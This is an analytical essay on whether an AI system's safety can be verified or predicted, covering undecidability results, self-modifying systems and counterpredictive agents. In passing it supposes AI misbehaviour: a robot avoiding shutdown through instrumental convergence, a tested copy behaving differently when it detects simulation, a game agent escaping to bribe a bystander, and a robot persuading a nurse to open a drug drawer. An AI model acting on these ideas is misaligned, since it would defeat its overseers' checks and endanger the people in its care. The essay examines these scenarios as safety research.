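For any sound checker, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program that the checker fails to clear. This program is only slightly longer than the checker itself, so the safe programs that a checker misses are not all enormous or impossible to find.

The program contains a copy of the checker and has access to its own code, which a standard theorem of computability guarantees is possible. It uses the checker to search for evidence that it is harmless, and opens the safe if it finds any. If the checker ever cleared this program, the program would open the safe, and the checker would have cleared a harmful program, which a sound checker never does. So the search goes on forever, the program never opens the safe, and the checker has failed to clear a harmless program. If the checker is *n* bits long, the program is *n* bits plus a fixed number for the search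 and the instruction to open the safe.

Pérez-Acle built these programs for four simple checkers that were between 64 and 409 characters long. Each program was just under 950 characters longer than its checker. None of the checkers cleared its program, and none of the programs opened the safe in 100,000 steps. A gatekeeper could add the missed program to a list of exceptions, but that would create a new checker, which would miss another program.

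It is less clear that this matters in practice. Nobody needs a program that only looks for its own safety certificate, so a gatekeeper loses nothing by rejecting it. It would be serious if the gatekeeper also rejected useful programs that are safe, but the theorem doesn't show how many of these there are.

A time limit makes the question decidable. If the gatekeeper only wants to know whether a program will open the safe within its first *T* steps, running it for *T* steps gives the answer. Pérez-Acle proves that reading the code isn't always quicker. A program can run the checker on its own code, open the safe if the verdict is "safe", and stop if the verdict is "unsafe". (People can similarly act against a prediction about themselves once they learn of it.) If this program gets the verdict early enough to act on it within the limit, the verdict is wrong. A checker that is always right must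 therefore take nearly *T* steps on this program, apart from a constant factor for the overhead of running one program inside another.

He also tested eight checkers, each against a program of this type written to defeat it, at eight limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program for the whole limit was right all eight times. The other seven were wrong every time, including checkers that ran half the steps, searched the code for the forbidden instruction, or flipped a coin. A checker that is faster than a full run on every program will have to make mistakes on some of them or sometimes decline to answer.

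### How often random programs cause trouble

Alfonseca and colleagues say that the best one can hope for in practice is an arbitrarily small error rate. A low error rate is possible only as an average over some population of programs. Pérez-Acle shows that even a checker that makes random choices can't have at least a two-thirds chance of being right on every program. If it did, one could calculate which of its answers was more probable for each program and so build a checker that was always right, which is impossible.

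Pérez-Acle measured the rate for one population. He generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple imaginary computer, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6 per cent of them ever performed the forbidden operation. He then tested what would happen if a gatekeeper ran each program for a fixed number of steps and passed it if nothing had gone wrong. (He left out programs whose true status he couldn't establish.)

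With an 8-step test, the gatekeeper missed none of the unsafe programs 4 instructions long, but 30.2 per cent of those 24 instructions long. At that length, a 16-step test missed 2.9 per cent and a 32-step test 0.2 per cent. A 64-step test missed two programs in the whole collection, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. Because so few programs were unsafe to begin with, only about one in 200 of the longest programs that passed even the 8-step test was unsafe.

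This is why Pérez-Acle calls the obstruction adversarial rather than typical. To get past a 128-step test, an unsafe program has to behave harmlessly for 128 steps and then do the forbidden thing. Someone who knows the length of the test, whatever it is, can easily write such a program, for example by making it count down from a large enough number first. Programs made of random instructions rarely behave this way. Half of the unsafe programs did the forbidden thing within about six steps.

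The result doesn't apply to ordinary software, because programmers often write code that waits, without meaning to deceive anyone. A payroll program may do nothing of interest until the last day of the month, billions of steps away. An AI system is even less like a random string of instructions, because its developers have trained it to pass tests. Pérez-Acle himself says that the simulations don't estimate how deployed agents behave and that other populations would give other rates. The simulations do show that proving a problem undecidable is no evidence that most cases of it are hard.

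### Whether harmfulness is a semantic property

Fox objects that Rice's theorem may not apply to the traits people care about. The theorem is about what a program computes, but a machine's safety may also depend on how it computes it. For example, two programs might give the same output for every input, but one of them temporarily writes a secret password into memory, where anyone who can watch the memory can steal it. Keeping the secret is therefore not a semantic property, because programs that compute the same function can differ in whether they keep it.

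Speed also matters. Fox imagines a self-driving bus carrying twenty schoolchildren that has less than a second to choose between going over a cliff, hitting a cyclist and hitting a car. A program that took an hour to work out the best choice would compute the same function as a fast one, but it would be too slow to drive the bus. Fox proves that a trait is not semantic if at least one program has it and having it requires finishing within some time limit. He concludes that it remains an open question whether one procedure could determine which machines are contained or moral.

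Fox is right that Rice's theorem can't settle the matter for such traits. But he concedes that "never gives a harmful output" is semantic and therefore undecidable, and that trait is very close to what the engineer wants to know about the drug drawer. He also proves that some traits that aren't semantic are undecidable. One example is "has an even number of lines and never opens the drawer". A test for this trait could be used to check whether any program never opens the drawer, since anyone can add a blank line to a program with an odd number of lines.

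Setting a deadline for each of the robot's decisions doesn't make the question decidable either, if the number of decisions has no limit. An example adapted from Pérez-Acle shows why. Suppose that on its *n*th day of service the robot runs the first *n* steps of some other program and gives a fatal dose if that program has finished by then. The robot decides quickly every day, since even after fifty years it has fewer than 20,000 steps to run. But whether it will ever kill depends on whether the other program ever halts.

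### Programs that always stop and machines that are finite

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, but argue that developers can limit themselves to building systems they can prove are aligned. They could start with a few components proved to be aligned and combine them only in ways proved to preserve alignment. Developers could build an unlimited number of systems this way, each with a proof that it is aligned.

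How well a proof about each part of a program carries over to the whole program depends on the property. A simple neural network always halts, because it has a finite number of layers and each layer does a fixed number of additions and multiplications. Harmlessness doesn't carry over so easily. One part of a robot's software might keep every dose of a painkiller within safe limits and another part might do the same for a sedative, yet the two drugs together could stop the patient's breathing. The developers would have to prove that the combination is safe, which may be the hardest step.

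Melo and colleagues also propose forcing AI systems to stop. If a network always halts and its input is *L* bits long, an assessor can in principle try all 2^*L* possible inputs and judge every output. This check can fail when someone puts the network in a loop, as developers do when they turn a language model into an agent, because the loop may go on forever. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that shuts the agent down after a set number of steps. This deals with the robot that runs another program for longer each day, because the robot can now run for only a limited number of days.

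The agent's behaviour is then decidable, but checking it can still take too long. A black-and-white picture of ten by ten dots has only 100 bits, but there are about 10³⁰ such pictures, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need 40 trillion years. Melo and colleagues recognise this and suggest a faster method, in which a second program judges each output as it comes and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless dummy. For the robot, this requires a program that can recognise a fatal instruction and a dummy that is harmless in every situation, and even doing nothing would be harmful if the patient were choking.

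A more general objection to the impossibility results is that every real computer is finite. A machine with *m* bits of memory can be in at most 2^*m* states. If it runs without new input for 2^*m* steps, it must have repeated a state and will cycle forever, so if it has done no harm by then, it never will. If a robot keeps receiving input, the assessor has to check every possible input in every state, but the number of cases is still finite. Strictly speaking, then, it is decidable whether a real machine will ever do harm.

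Pérez-Acle replies that a finite check can still be infeasible. A machine with just 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. He proves that no shortcut around exhaustive checking always works. Any checker that is always right about machines with *m* bits of memory needs, for some program, a number of steps roughly proportional to 2^*m*. The checker also needs at least about as much memory as the machines it checks. Melo and colleagues similarly argue that checking a computer takes a much bigger one, which itself needs an even bigger one to check it.

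This reply convinces me that we can't check all finite machines by brute force. But it has the same limit as the original theorems, because it only concerns checkers that must be right about every program of a given size. We can easily prove that a machine with a billion bits of memory and no connection to the drug drawer is safe, without going through its states.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

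In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) draws the much stronger conclusion that only narrow systems, which have stopped changing what they compute, can ever have a lasting certificate of safety. He grants that one can check a single, fixed, finite system by exhaustive search, although the search may be hopelessly long. But he argues that a general AI would keep rewriting itself, so a certificate for its current version would not show that later versions are safe.

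Part of Gumbau Mezquita's case is a reply to Melo and colleagues. He relies on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950, which implies that no procedure can list exactly those statements that hold in every finite structure. He infers that nobody can certify safety across all possible hardware, and he thinks a self-modifying system requires such certification. But a robot that rewrites its code changes only the contents of its memory. As long as it stays on the same hardware, every state it can reach is one of the original 2^*m*. The search is no more practical than before, but it remains finite. Trakhtenbrot's theorem becomes relevant only if the robot can move to other machines of unlimited size.

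In his main argument, Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a fixed rule that turns each program into its next version. He proves that for certain rules, no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it has the same safety status as its next version, meaning that both are safe or both are unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property. From this, he infers that even if we know the current version is safe, no algorithm can decide whether the next one will be.

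That doesn't follow, as his own example shows. In the example, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and the rule produces a version that can answer at most one input, the number 0. If the current version is safe, the next one isn't, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is right every time. The theorem's undecidability comes entirely from not knowing whether the current version is safe, but the inference assumes that we do know.

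Other rules do make the next step undecidable. Suppose that before answering anything, the new version must search through the old version's answers until it finds a 1. If the old version never answers 1, the new one searches forever. Even when we know that the old version answers every input, no procedure can always determine whether any of those answers is a 1. So Gumbau Mezquita's claim is true for some rules of self-modification, but his theorem doesn't establish it for all the rules it covers.

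The claim that only systems that have stopped changing can have a lasting certificate is false even under his own assumptions. He defines a safe program as one that answers every input. A counterexample is the rule that if a program's answer to the input 0 is even, the next version adds 2 to all the program's answers, and otherwise the next version never answers anything. This rule turns some safe programs into unsafe ones, as his theorem requires. But if the first version answers 0 to every input, the next answers 2 to every input, then 4, then 6. The program never stops changing, and it is easy to prove that every version is safe.

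Gumbau Mezquita's broader thesis, that no system expressive enough to be a general intelligence can be certified, doesn't follow from a theorem about all programs at once. A program that adds 2 to its answers isn't a general intelligence, but the robot that can simulate any program and has no access to the drug drawer is as expressive as a computer can be. Even if it rewrote its simulations without limit, the proof that it never opens the drawer would hold as long as it couldn't alter the connection to the drawer. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting self-modification in some such way avoids his theorem but sacrifices some capacity for self-improvement.

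The robot with no access to the drawer might still talk a nurse into opening it. This is a more serious problem for the engineer than undecidability, because the proof covers only one operation and people can die in many other ways. Pérez-Acle likewise says his forbidden operation is a specified event, not a model of harm.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a second AI can't solve the problem by supervising the first, since the second would have to be just as general and would need a supervisor of its own. This assumes that the supervisor has to work out for itself whether each change is safe. If the first system has to supply a proof of safety with every change, the supervisor can be a simple program that checks proofs line by line.

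In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a self-modifying system called the "Gödel machine". As *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes it, the system rewrites part of its own code only after finding a proof that the change raises its expected utility, a measure of how well it can expect to achieve its goals. It would accept any change that met this condition, even a dangerous one, but a designer could also require a proof that the change is safe. If the first version was safe and the proofs were correct, every later version would then be safe too. The system would, however, have to forgo any safe improvement that it couldn't prove safe.

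## Predicting an agent that is smarter than the predictor or knows the prediction

The computability results concern checkers that must handle every possible program. Two other arguments apply even when there is only one agent to predict. The agent may be smarter than the predictor, or it may learn the prediction and do something else.

### Vinge's principle

Anyone who knew every move a stronger chess player was going to make could play just as well by making those moves, so a weaker player can't know them all. *Vinge's Principle*, from the online reference work Arbital (Yudkowsky wrote most of its material on AI), applies this argument to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's programmers wanted it to play better than they did, so they had to give up being able to predict its moves without a computer's help. The principle is named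 after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who complained that writers run into this problem whenever they imagine minds greater than their own.

Deep Blue's programmers still knew that it would try to win, and they had good reason to think it would succeed. Yudkowsky calls this state of mind Vingean uncertainty. As an agent becomes more capable, an observer becomes less sure of its next action but more sure that it will reach its goal.

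Yudkowsky contrasts uncertainty about a smarter agent's moves with uncertainty about random ones. Suppose a spectator assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and a second machine picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The spectator is equally unsure of both machines' next moves, but expects Deep Blue to win and the random machine to lose. A strange move by Deep Blue is probably good for a reason the spectator missed, while a strange move by the random machine is probably bad.

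The Elo rating system, which chess federations use to rank players, shows how precise a forecast of the result can be. If one player's rating is *D* points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. For a gap of 400 points, this is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, so the stronger player should score about 91 points in 100 games. For a gap of 800 points it is 0.99. The weaker player can work this out without foreseeing a single move. Even someone who had an even chance of guessing each of the opponent's moves would guess all 40 moves of a game only about once in a trillion games.

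The forecast also omits how the individual games will go. A score of 91 could come from 91 wins and 9 losses, or from 82 wins and 18 draws, and the stronger player may or may not sacrifice a queen along the way.

### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turned Vinge's principle into a formal impossibility claim. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, says that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a system smarter than humans, even if they know its ultimate goals. His proof goes as follows:

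1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. Someone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.

The supposition leads to a contradiction, so Yampolskiy concludes that it is false.

The second step doesn't account for time. A reader of Arbital objects that a person could carry out Deep Blue's calculations on paper and so predict its moves exactly. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person checking one position a second would need more than six years to retrace one second of its work. The prediction would arrive centuries after the game, too late to help anyone play it. Some predictors, however, have more time than the agent. An engineer, for example, can spend months studying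 a decision that a robot will have to make in a second.

The third step fails if the predictor has a copy of the agent. Someone with a second Deep Blue, set up identically and given the same position, could predict the first machine's move without being good at chess. An engineer can do the same with a robot's software by running it in a simulated home, although the copy may behave differently if it detects the simulation. In *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, a short restatement of his joint work with Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Kuhn objects that it is feasible to run a chess program to find out what it has learned, but not to do this with a potentially dangerous general AI. Whether he is right depends on how well the engineer can isolate the copy.

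The third step also requires the person to predict *all* the decisions. A beginner can often tell that a grandmaster will recapture a queen, and a genius's secretary may know that he always takes his tea at four. Neither has to be as clever as the person they are predicting. The proof shows only that no unaided person can foresee, in time to use the predictions, every decision of an agent that reliably makes better decisions than any person could. A person might still foresee the few decisions that matter.

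Often an assessor needs to predict only some property of an action, not the action itself. If a strong chess program chooses only from a correct list of legal moves, we can be certain that its move will be legal without knowing which move it will play. The robot with no connection to the drug drawer is predictable in the same way, however intelligent it is.

Superior intelligence may not help the agent if the task is simple enough. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategies. It also warns that the player might turn its circuits into a radio transmitter, get onto the internet and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. The simplicity of the game protects the human only if the agent cannot act outside the game. An agent can also be unpredictable without being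 smarter than the predictor, since it may search among options that humans find hard to think about.

An assessor who can't foresee a plan may still recognise whether it is good or bad once the agent has produced it. Most chess players can follow a forced checkmate they would never have found. The engineer could therefore require the robot to submit each plan before acting on it. This doesn't work if the plan relies on facts the engineer doesn't know. Arbital gives the example of showing a sketch of an air conditioner to someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They wouldn't recognise it as a solution, and presumably wouldn't notice if the sketch showed a bomb instead.

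Yampolskiy accepts much of this. He says statistical prediction can do better than chance, and he cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on physical processes whose large-scale behaviour is predictable even though there is no short cut for calculating their details. He also quotes the observation that even an arbitrarily smart agent shouldn't be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals. Yet he concludes that unpredictability makes "100% safe AI" forever impossible. His proof shows only that we can't list a superintelligence's actions in advance, and we wouldn't need such a list to guarantee safety if we had another way to rule out the harmful ones.

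### Knowing the goal but not the means

Under Vingean uncertainty, the engineer can expect a very capable robot with the right goal to achieve that goal. This forecast covers only what is in the goal, so it doesn't fully solve the engineer's problem.

Suppose the robot's goal is to keep its patients' pain as low as possible. The engineer can confidently predict that they will be in very little pain, but can't tell from this whether they will be alive, because dead patients feel no pain either. Making the robot more capable strengthens the prediction about pain. But if killing the patients is the most effective way to reduce their pain, and nothing in the goal counts against it, greater capability is also a reason to expect the robot to kill them.

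If the goal also gives enough weight to keeping patients alive, we can predict by the same reasoning that the robot will keep them alive as far as it can. The goal must then also cover visitors, nurses and the patients next door. Yampolskiy claims that there are infinitely many ways to reach any desirable state of the world and that the great majority are unsafe. This shows that naming a desirable end is not enough to ensure safety, but it doesn't give a probability of harm, because he offers no method for counting the ways and a capable agent doesn't choose among them at random.

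An agent's goal can help us predict its means when those means would serve almost any goal. Yampolskiy expects all sufficiently intelligent agents to converge on the same intermediate aims, which AI researchers call instrumental convergence. For example, a robot can't relieve pain if someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off, whatever its other goals are. Whether it would kill a person who reached for the switch depends on the rest of its goal and on whether it has an easier way to stop them.

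### Whether prediction comes before good values

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum claim that prediction is a more basic problem than giving AI systems the right values, partly in response to this kind of reasoning. They anticipate the objection that knowing an agent's goals is enough, and answer that the assessor can't know the goals without first solving the prediction problem. They argue this separately for three views of what a goal is.

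On one view, a goal is a pattern in what an agent does. Rabbits desire carrots in the sense that they tend to eat them. To find out whether a robot wants to hurt people, an assessor then has to find out whether it tends to hurt them, which was the original question. On another view, a goal is something a system picks up in training. The assessor then has to discover what the system picked up, and trainers can easily be mistaken about this, as they were with the robot that learned to prefer red floors.

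The remaining view is that engineers write the goal directly into the system. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that knowing such a goal would solve the prediction problem, but they call such goals a "technological fantasy" for general AI. Developers train the most promising systems to reduce a measure of error, and knowing that measure is little help in predicting what the finished system will do. Deep Blue's programmers were confident that it would try to win because it followed instructions people had written to look for winning positions. The developers of a trained system have no equivalent basis for confidence.

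Someone who has watched a hundred rabbits eat carrots can predict that the next one will too. This ordinary inference from past cases can go wrong, but it doesn't assume its conclusion, so the charge that the rabbit view is circular is hasty. The prediction's reliability depends on how well the pattern holds in new circumstances.

A second reply is that a system could have the right values even if nobody could predict it, just as a child may grow up kind without her parents having foreseen it. This is true, so building a well-behaved machine doesn't strictly require solving the prediction problem. But an engineer who has to decide whether to release the system needs to know that its values are right.

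Readers of *Taming the Fire of Intelligence* raised two further objections. One said that the hope of proving a superintelligent system safe had always been futile, and that most researchers had long accepted this. Kuhn replied that even people who are already pessimistic about giving AI the right values should become more so once they see that it requires predicting what the AI will do. Another reader pointed out that an unpredictable system isn't necessarily unsafe. Concluding that it is, this reader thought, requires assuming that safe systems are a vanishingly small share of all possible superintelligences, which nobody has shown. Kuhn answered that he relies only on the weaker view that ignorance of a system's goals makes caution rational. Caution may be a good policy when mistakes are catastrophic, but the need for it isn't evidence that any particular system would do harm.

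Finding out what an agent wants, from its design and past behavior, is one of the main ways of predicting what it will do. So although Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right that anyone who certifies an agent's values is making a prediction about it, that doesn't mean prediction is a separate task to finish first.

### The self-prediction argument

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that nobody could ever have a method that predicts with certainty whether a highly intelligent agent is safe. Their argument has two premises:

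1. No intelligent system can predict the results of its own deliberation with certainty before it deliberates.
2. If there were a method that predicted whether a sufficiently intelligent agent would do harm, the agent could use it to predict with certainty the results of its own deliberations about harmful acts.

If both premises are true, no such method exists. The first is defended as intuitively plausible, because a decision depends on weighing the reasons and one can't get the result without doing the weighing. The second rests on the assumptions that the method must be simpler than the agent and that a sufficiently intelligent agent can use anything sufficiently simpler than itself.

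Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that an outside observer with detailed knowledge of someone's brain might predict whether that person will choose pasta or ratatouille, as long as the prediction takes more calculation than the decision. They also concede that people can predict their own choices with high probability, for instance that they won't have ice cream for dinner. So the argument doesn't rule out probabilistic predictions or predictions by methods more complex than the agent. But they doubt that a more complex method would help, because it might itself be a general intelligence and would then need its own predictor.

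They have a separate objection to probabilistic methods, based on a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby. They interpret the theorem to mean that anything that controls a system subject to random disturbances must have the same structure as that system, so a controller for a dangerous AI would be about as complex and dangerous as the AI. This can't be true of control in every sense. A thermostat controls a room's temperature without containing anything like a replica of the air, and a locked drawer keeps a robot away from the morphine without modelling the robot's thoughts.

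Even when the prediction is certain, the argument doesn't distinguish between an agent knowing which option it will choose and knowing only that its choice will fall within some range. The robot with no connection to the drug drawer could know, before weighing any reasons, that it won't open the drawer, even if it can't yet know what it will do instead. If a safety method proves only that an agent's choice will fall within some range, an agent that uses the method on itself learns nothing that ends its deliberation early, so the first premise is no obstacle to the method.

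### Telling an agent what it will do

A stronger conflict arises when the agent learns the prediction and can act on it. In *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, Donald MacKay, a physicist who studied the brain, discusses a man who is about to choose between porridge and prunes for breakfast. He supposes that a super-observer knows everything about the man's brain and surroundings and has unlimited powers of calculation. If the observer shows the man a written prediction, reading it changes his brain, so the prediction no longer describes the brain it was meant for. The observer can try to allow for this change, but must then allow for the effect of the revised prediction, and so on without end. MacKay published the best-known version of this argument in 1960.

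MacKay thinks this distinguishes voluntary acts from involuntary ones. If someone who is about to sneeze reads that he will sneeze, he sneezes anyway. But a prediction of a voluntary act is only "an invitation to choose how to act". MacKay adds that if the brain works deterministically, the observer could still forecast the man's choice correctly, as long as he doesn't tell the man the forecast.

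The regress doesn't always go on forever. What matters is how the man would respond to each prediction, and with two options there are only four possibilities:

| If told "porridge" | If told "prunes" | Announcement that comes true |
|---|---|---|
| Eats porridge | Eats porridge | "Porridge" |
| Eats prunes | Eats prunes | "Prunes" |
| Eats porridge | Eats prunes | Either |
| Eats prunes | Eats porridge | Neither |

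An observer who knows which row describes the man can announce a correct prediction in three of the four rows. MacKay could reply that even in those three rows the man is able to prove the observer wrong. That ability may matter for free will, but a predictor wants to know whether the man will use it.

Feucht (1999), in *Determinism and the Semidecidability of a Free Choice*, gives a similar argument about beliefs. The prediction "you will believe this" is true if the person believes it. Feucht thinks that "you will not believe this" has no settled truth value. That seems wrong, since it is true if the person doesn't believe it. The only odd thing is that this person can never believe it and be right, although everyone else can.

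### Scriven's theorem and the hidden premise

Only the man in the last row of the table is a counterpredictive agent, one that learns what has been predicted of it and does something else. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that such an agent can defeat even a predictor who keeps the prediction secret. He assumed that the agent chooses rationally between two or more options and values surprising the predictor more than the difference between its best and worst options. He also assumed that the agent has all of the predictor's information and can work out everything that information implies before choosing.

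Suppose the information implied that the agent would eat porridge. The agent would draw the same conclusion, infer that the predictor expected porridge, and eat prunes. The information would then imply something false, which true information can't do. So if the information is true, it implies no prediction. Scriven contrasts this with ordinary self-defeating forecasts, which can still come true if the forecaster keeps them secret: "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." On his account, the predictor has to hide both the prediction and some of the evidence from such an agent.

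In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, David Lewis and Jane Richardson found a gap in Scriven's proof. They explain that the predictor's failure matters only if the predictor had enough time and computing power to finish the prediction. The agent also needs enough to duplicate the predictor's work. But how much calculation each needs depends on how much the other does. Scriven assumed that both could have enough at once, an assumption Lewis and Richardson call the Compatibility Premise.

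A simple case shows why the premise is doubtful. Suppose the predictor and the agent each work by simulating the other, and simulating either one takes more steps than it can perform itself. They can't both finish, because each would have to be able to perform more steps than the other. If the predictor has more computing power, it finishes and the agent doesn't, so the prediction is correct. If the agent has more, the predictor can only guess.

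Lewis and Richardson accept that for every predictor there could be an agent that escapes it, but they deny that one agent could escape every possible predictor, unless it could calculate forever. Their objection seems decisive against Scriven's claim that some human behaviour is unpredictable in principle. It helps less in practice, because an agent with far more computing power than the engineer predicting it can escape the prediction. The engineer might still succeed by withholding information, because the agent can't simulate the engineer's reasoning without knowing what the engineer knows.

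### When the predictor must reveal the answer

More computing power doesn't help a predictor that has to tell the agent its prediction before the agent acts. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box that flashes red when given the prediction "green" and green when given the prediction "red". The box is simple to build, but no predictor, however powerful, can give it a correct prediction.

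Anyone who sees a predictor enter "green" into the box can tell that the red light will come on. The predictor can tell too, and could write "red" on paper and seal it in an envelope. This secret prediction would be correct because the box responds only to what someone enters. Scriven also notes that the number of predictors an agent can prove wrong is at most one less than the number of options it has, so if one person announces "red" and another announces "green", one of them will be right.

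The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote in 1814 that an intellect which knew all the forces in nature and the positions of all its parts could calculate the whole future. If the world is deterministic, meaning that its laws and its complete state at one time fix everything that happens later, such an intellect ought to be able to predict the box. Yet it would fail if it had to reveal its prediction, so the box seems to be a counterexample to his claim. Determinism doesn't remove this difficulty, because the box is itself a deterministic machine.

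Ismael resolves the puzzle by distinguishing between a predictor outside the world and one inside it. A predictor outside could know the world's complete state and calculate what the box will do. A predictor inside faces two obstacles. First, they can never be sure they know the complete state, because something they haven't counted could still arrive and change the outcome. In relativity theory, for instance, light may be on its way from places they have not yet received any signal from. Second, their own prediction is one of the causes of what the box does. The box does the opposite of whatever they enter, so no prediction they enter can be correct.

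The difficulty doesn't depend on determinism either. If a faulty switch let one revealed prediction in 100 come true, the box's behaviour would be partly random, but revealed predictions would still nearly always be wrong. An agent can also make itself unpredictable by tossing a coin, but the predictor then has an even chance of being right, whereas the reliable box makes every revealed prediction false. Ismael reports that Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers use the puzzle to argue that people could have "take-it-or-leave-it control" over revealed predictions even in a deterministic world. A person may accept some predictions and reject others, depending on who makes them and why.

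Philosophers disagree about whether the halting problem is the source of the difficulty. Turing's result closely resembles these cases because it also depends on a program that does the opposite of what is predicted. The comparison fits Scriven's agent, which has to calculate the prediction. It fits the box much less well, because the box always halts and its response to each input is obvious, so there is no undecidable question about it.

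### Agents with no wish to defy anyone

These arguments are about agents that want to prove the predictor wrong, or that someone has built to do so. Scriven says his theorem doesn't apply to anyone else, and he accepts that much human behaviour remains predictable even when people know the prediction. If an engineer tells a well-disposed robot that it will not poison anyone, the robot has no reason to poison someone just to prove the engineer wrong.

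Scriven's condition shows how unusual an agent would have to be to kill out of defiance. Suppose giving a patient the correct dose is worth 100 to the robot and killing the patient is worth minus a million. To meet the condition, the robot would have to value surprising the engineer at more than 1,000,100. A robot that would kill to surprise the engineer must therefore care enormously about surprises or very little about killing, and it was dangerous before anyone predicted its behavior. The engineer may be able to discover that danger without predicting what the robot will do on a given day.

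An agent can react to a prediction even if it doesn't want to defy anyone. Scriven gives the example of an insurer that turns down a driver with a terrible record. The driver realises that the insurer expects another serious accident and starts to take more care. The insurer's forecast may have been good at the time, but it may turn out false because the driver worked it out.

A forecaster can sometimes allow for such reactions. Herbert Simon showed, in a result Scriven discusses, that under some circumstances a published forecast of a group's behaviour can be exactly right. As an invented example, suppose a candidate would get 56 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and that for each point above 50 in the forecast, half a point of the vote moves to the underdog. A forecast of 56 would reduce the candidate's vote to 53. But a forecast of 54 would reduce it from 56 to 54, and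 so be correct.

Scriven objects that voters may react abruptly. If enough of the candidate's supporters switch sides as soon as he is forecast to win, he loses whenever forecasters predict a win and wins whenever they predict a loss. No published forecast can then get the winner right, though a pollster who keeps the forecast secret can still be right. The voters may switch only because they think they know how the others will vote, not because they want to prove the forecasters wrong.

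A prediction of violence also changes what other people do. If the engineer predicts that the robot will kill a patient, the manufacturer will probably keep it in the laboratory, and nobody will die. The prediction "this robot will kill someone" is then false, but "this robot would kill someone within a year if we released it" may still be true. The engineer can't check the second prediction by waiting, because the warning led the manufacturer not to release the robot.

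## What past behaviour reveals about behaviour in new situations

The engineer has to use the robot's behaviour in places where it has already worked to judge what it would do in a home it has never entered. Suppose it has spent a year on a trial ward and has given only doses that a doctor ordered. It may obey only doctors, or it may obey anyone who gives orders confidently, which only doctors did on that ward. Both explanations fit every dose in the record, but they lead to different predictions about what the robot would do if a confident visitor told it to triple a dose.

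This is a case of underdetermination, in which the evidence fits several hypotheses that disagree about cases nobody has observed. One order from a confident visitor would help a great deal in telling the two explanations apart, but another thousand doses on the same ward wouldn't, because both explanations predict them equally well. The engineer can separate the hypotheses with such a test unless nobody has thought of one or running it would be too dangerous.

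### Goals and mistakes

People usually predict what someone will do in a new situation by working out from past behaviour what that person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't reveal what an agent wants, even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. They divide an agent into a reward function *R*, which gives each action in each state a score between −1 and 1, and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy. The pair fits an agent with policy π if *p*(*R*) = π.

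Their first theorem is that any reward function at all can fit any policy. To prove it, take the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. For example, suppose a nurse nearly always gives the right dose but sometimes misreads a label at the end of a long shift. All of these descriptions fit her behaviour:

- She wants her patients to recover, and she gets careless when she is tired.
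- She wants to do precisely what she does, misreadings included, and she plans perfectly.
- She wants nothing and acts from habit.
- She wants her patients to die, but she plans so badly that she nearly always does the opposite of what would kill them.

Negating both the reward function and the planner in the first description gives the last one. The two negations cancel, so the policy stays the same.

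Choosing the simplest description would not single out the first, kindly one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying *p* to *R* gives π, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than π itself. Given π, the habit and perfect-planning descriptions need only a few more lines of code, so they are among the simplest. The murderous description is about as complex as the kindly one, since it adds only the minus signs. All this assumes a programming language in which such operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the kindly description is complicated because it has to record human biases in detail, such as how far an irrelevant number sways what people will pay, and why it sways them more for chocolate than for wine.

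Yet people often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which they can't have learned from observation alone. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour often assume that an agent is noisily rational, meaning that it takes better actions more often than worse ones. This assumption rules out the idea that a nurse who usually gives the right dose is trying to kill her patients. But it fails when mistakes are systematic, since a nurse who misread the same label every day would seem to want to give the wrong dose.

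This ambiguity does not prevent prediction, because all four descriptions agree about what the nurse will do in every situation. An engineer who knew all of this behaviour would know whether the robot would kill, without knowing why. The ambiguity becomes dangerous when something changes the planner but not the goal. Suppose a software update makes the robot better at planning. If it wanted its patients to recover, it will now make fewer mistakes. If it wanted them to die and planned badly, it will start to succeed, even though its past behaviour would have looked the same in both cases.

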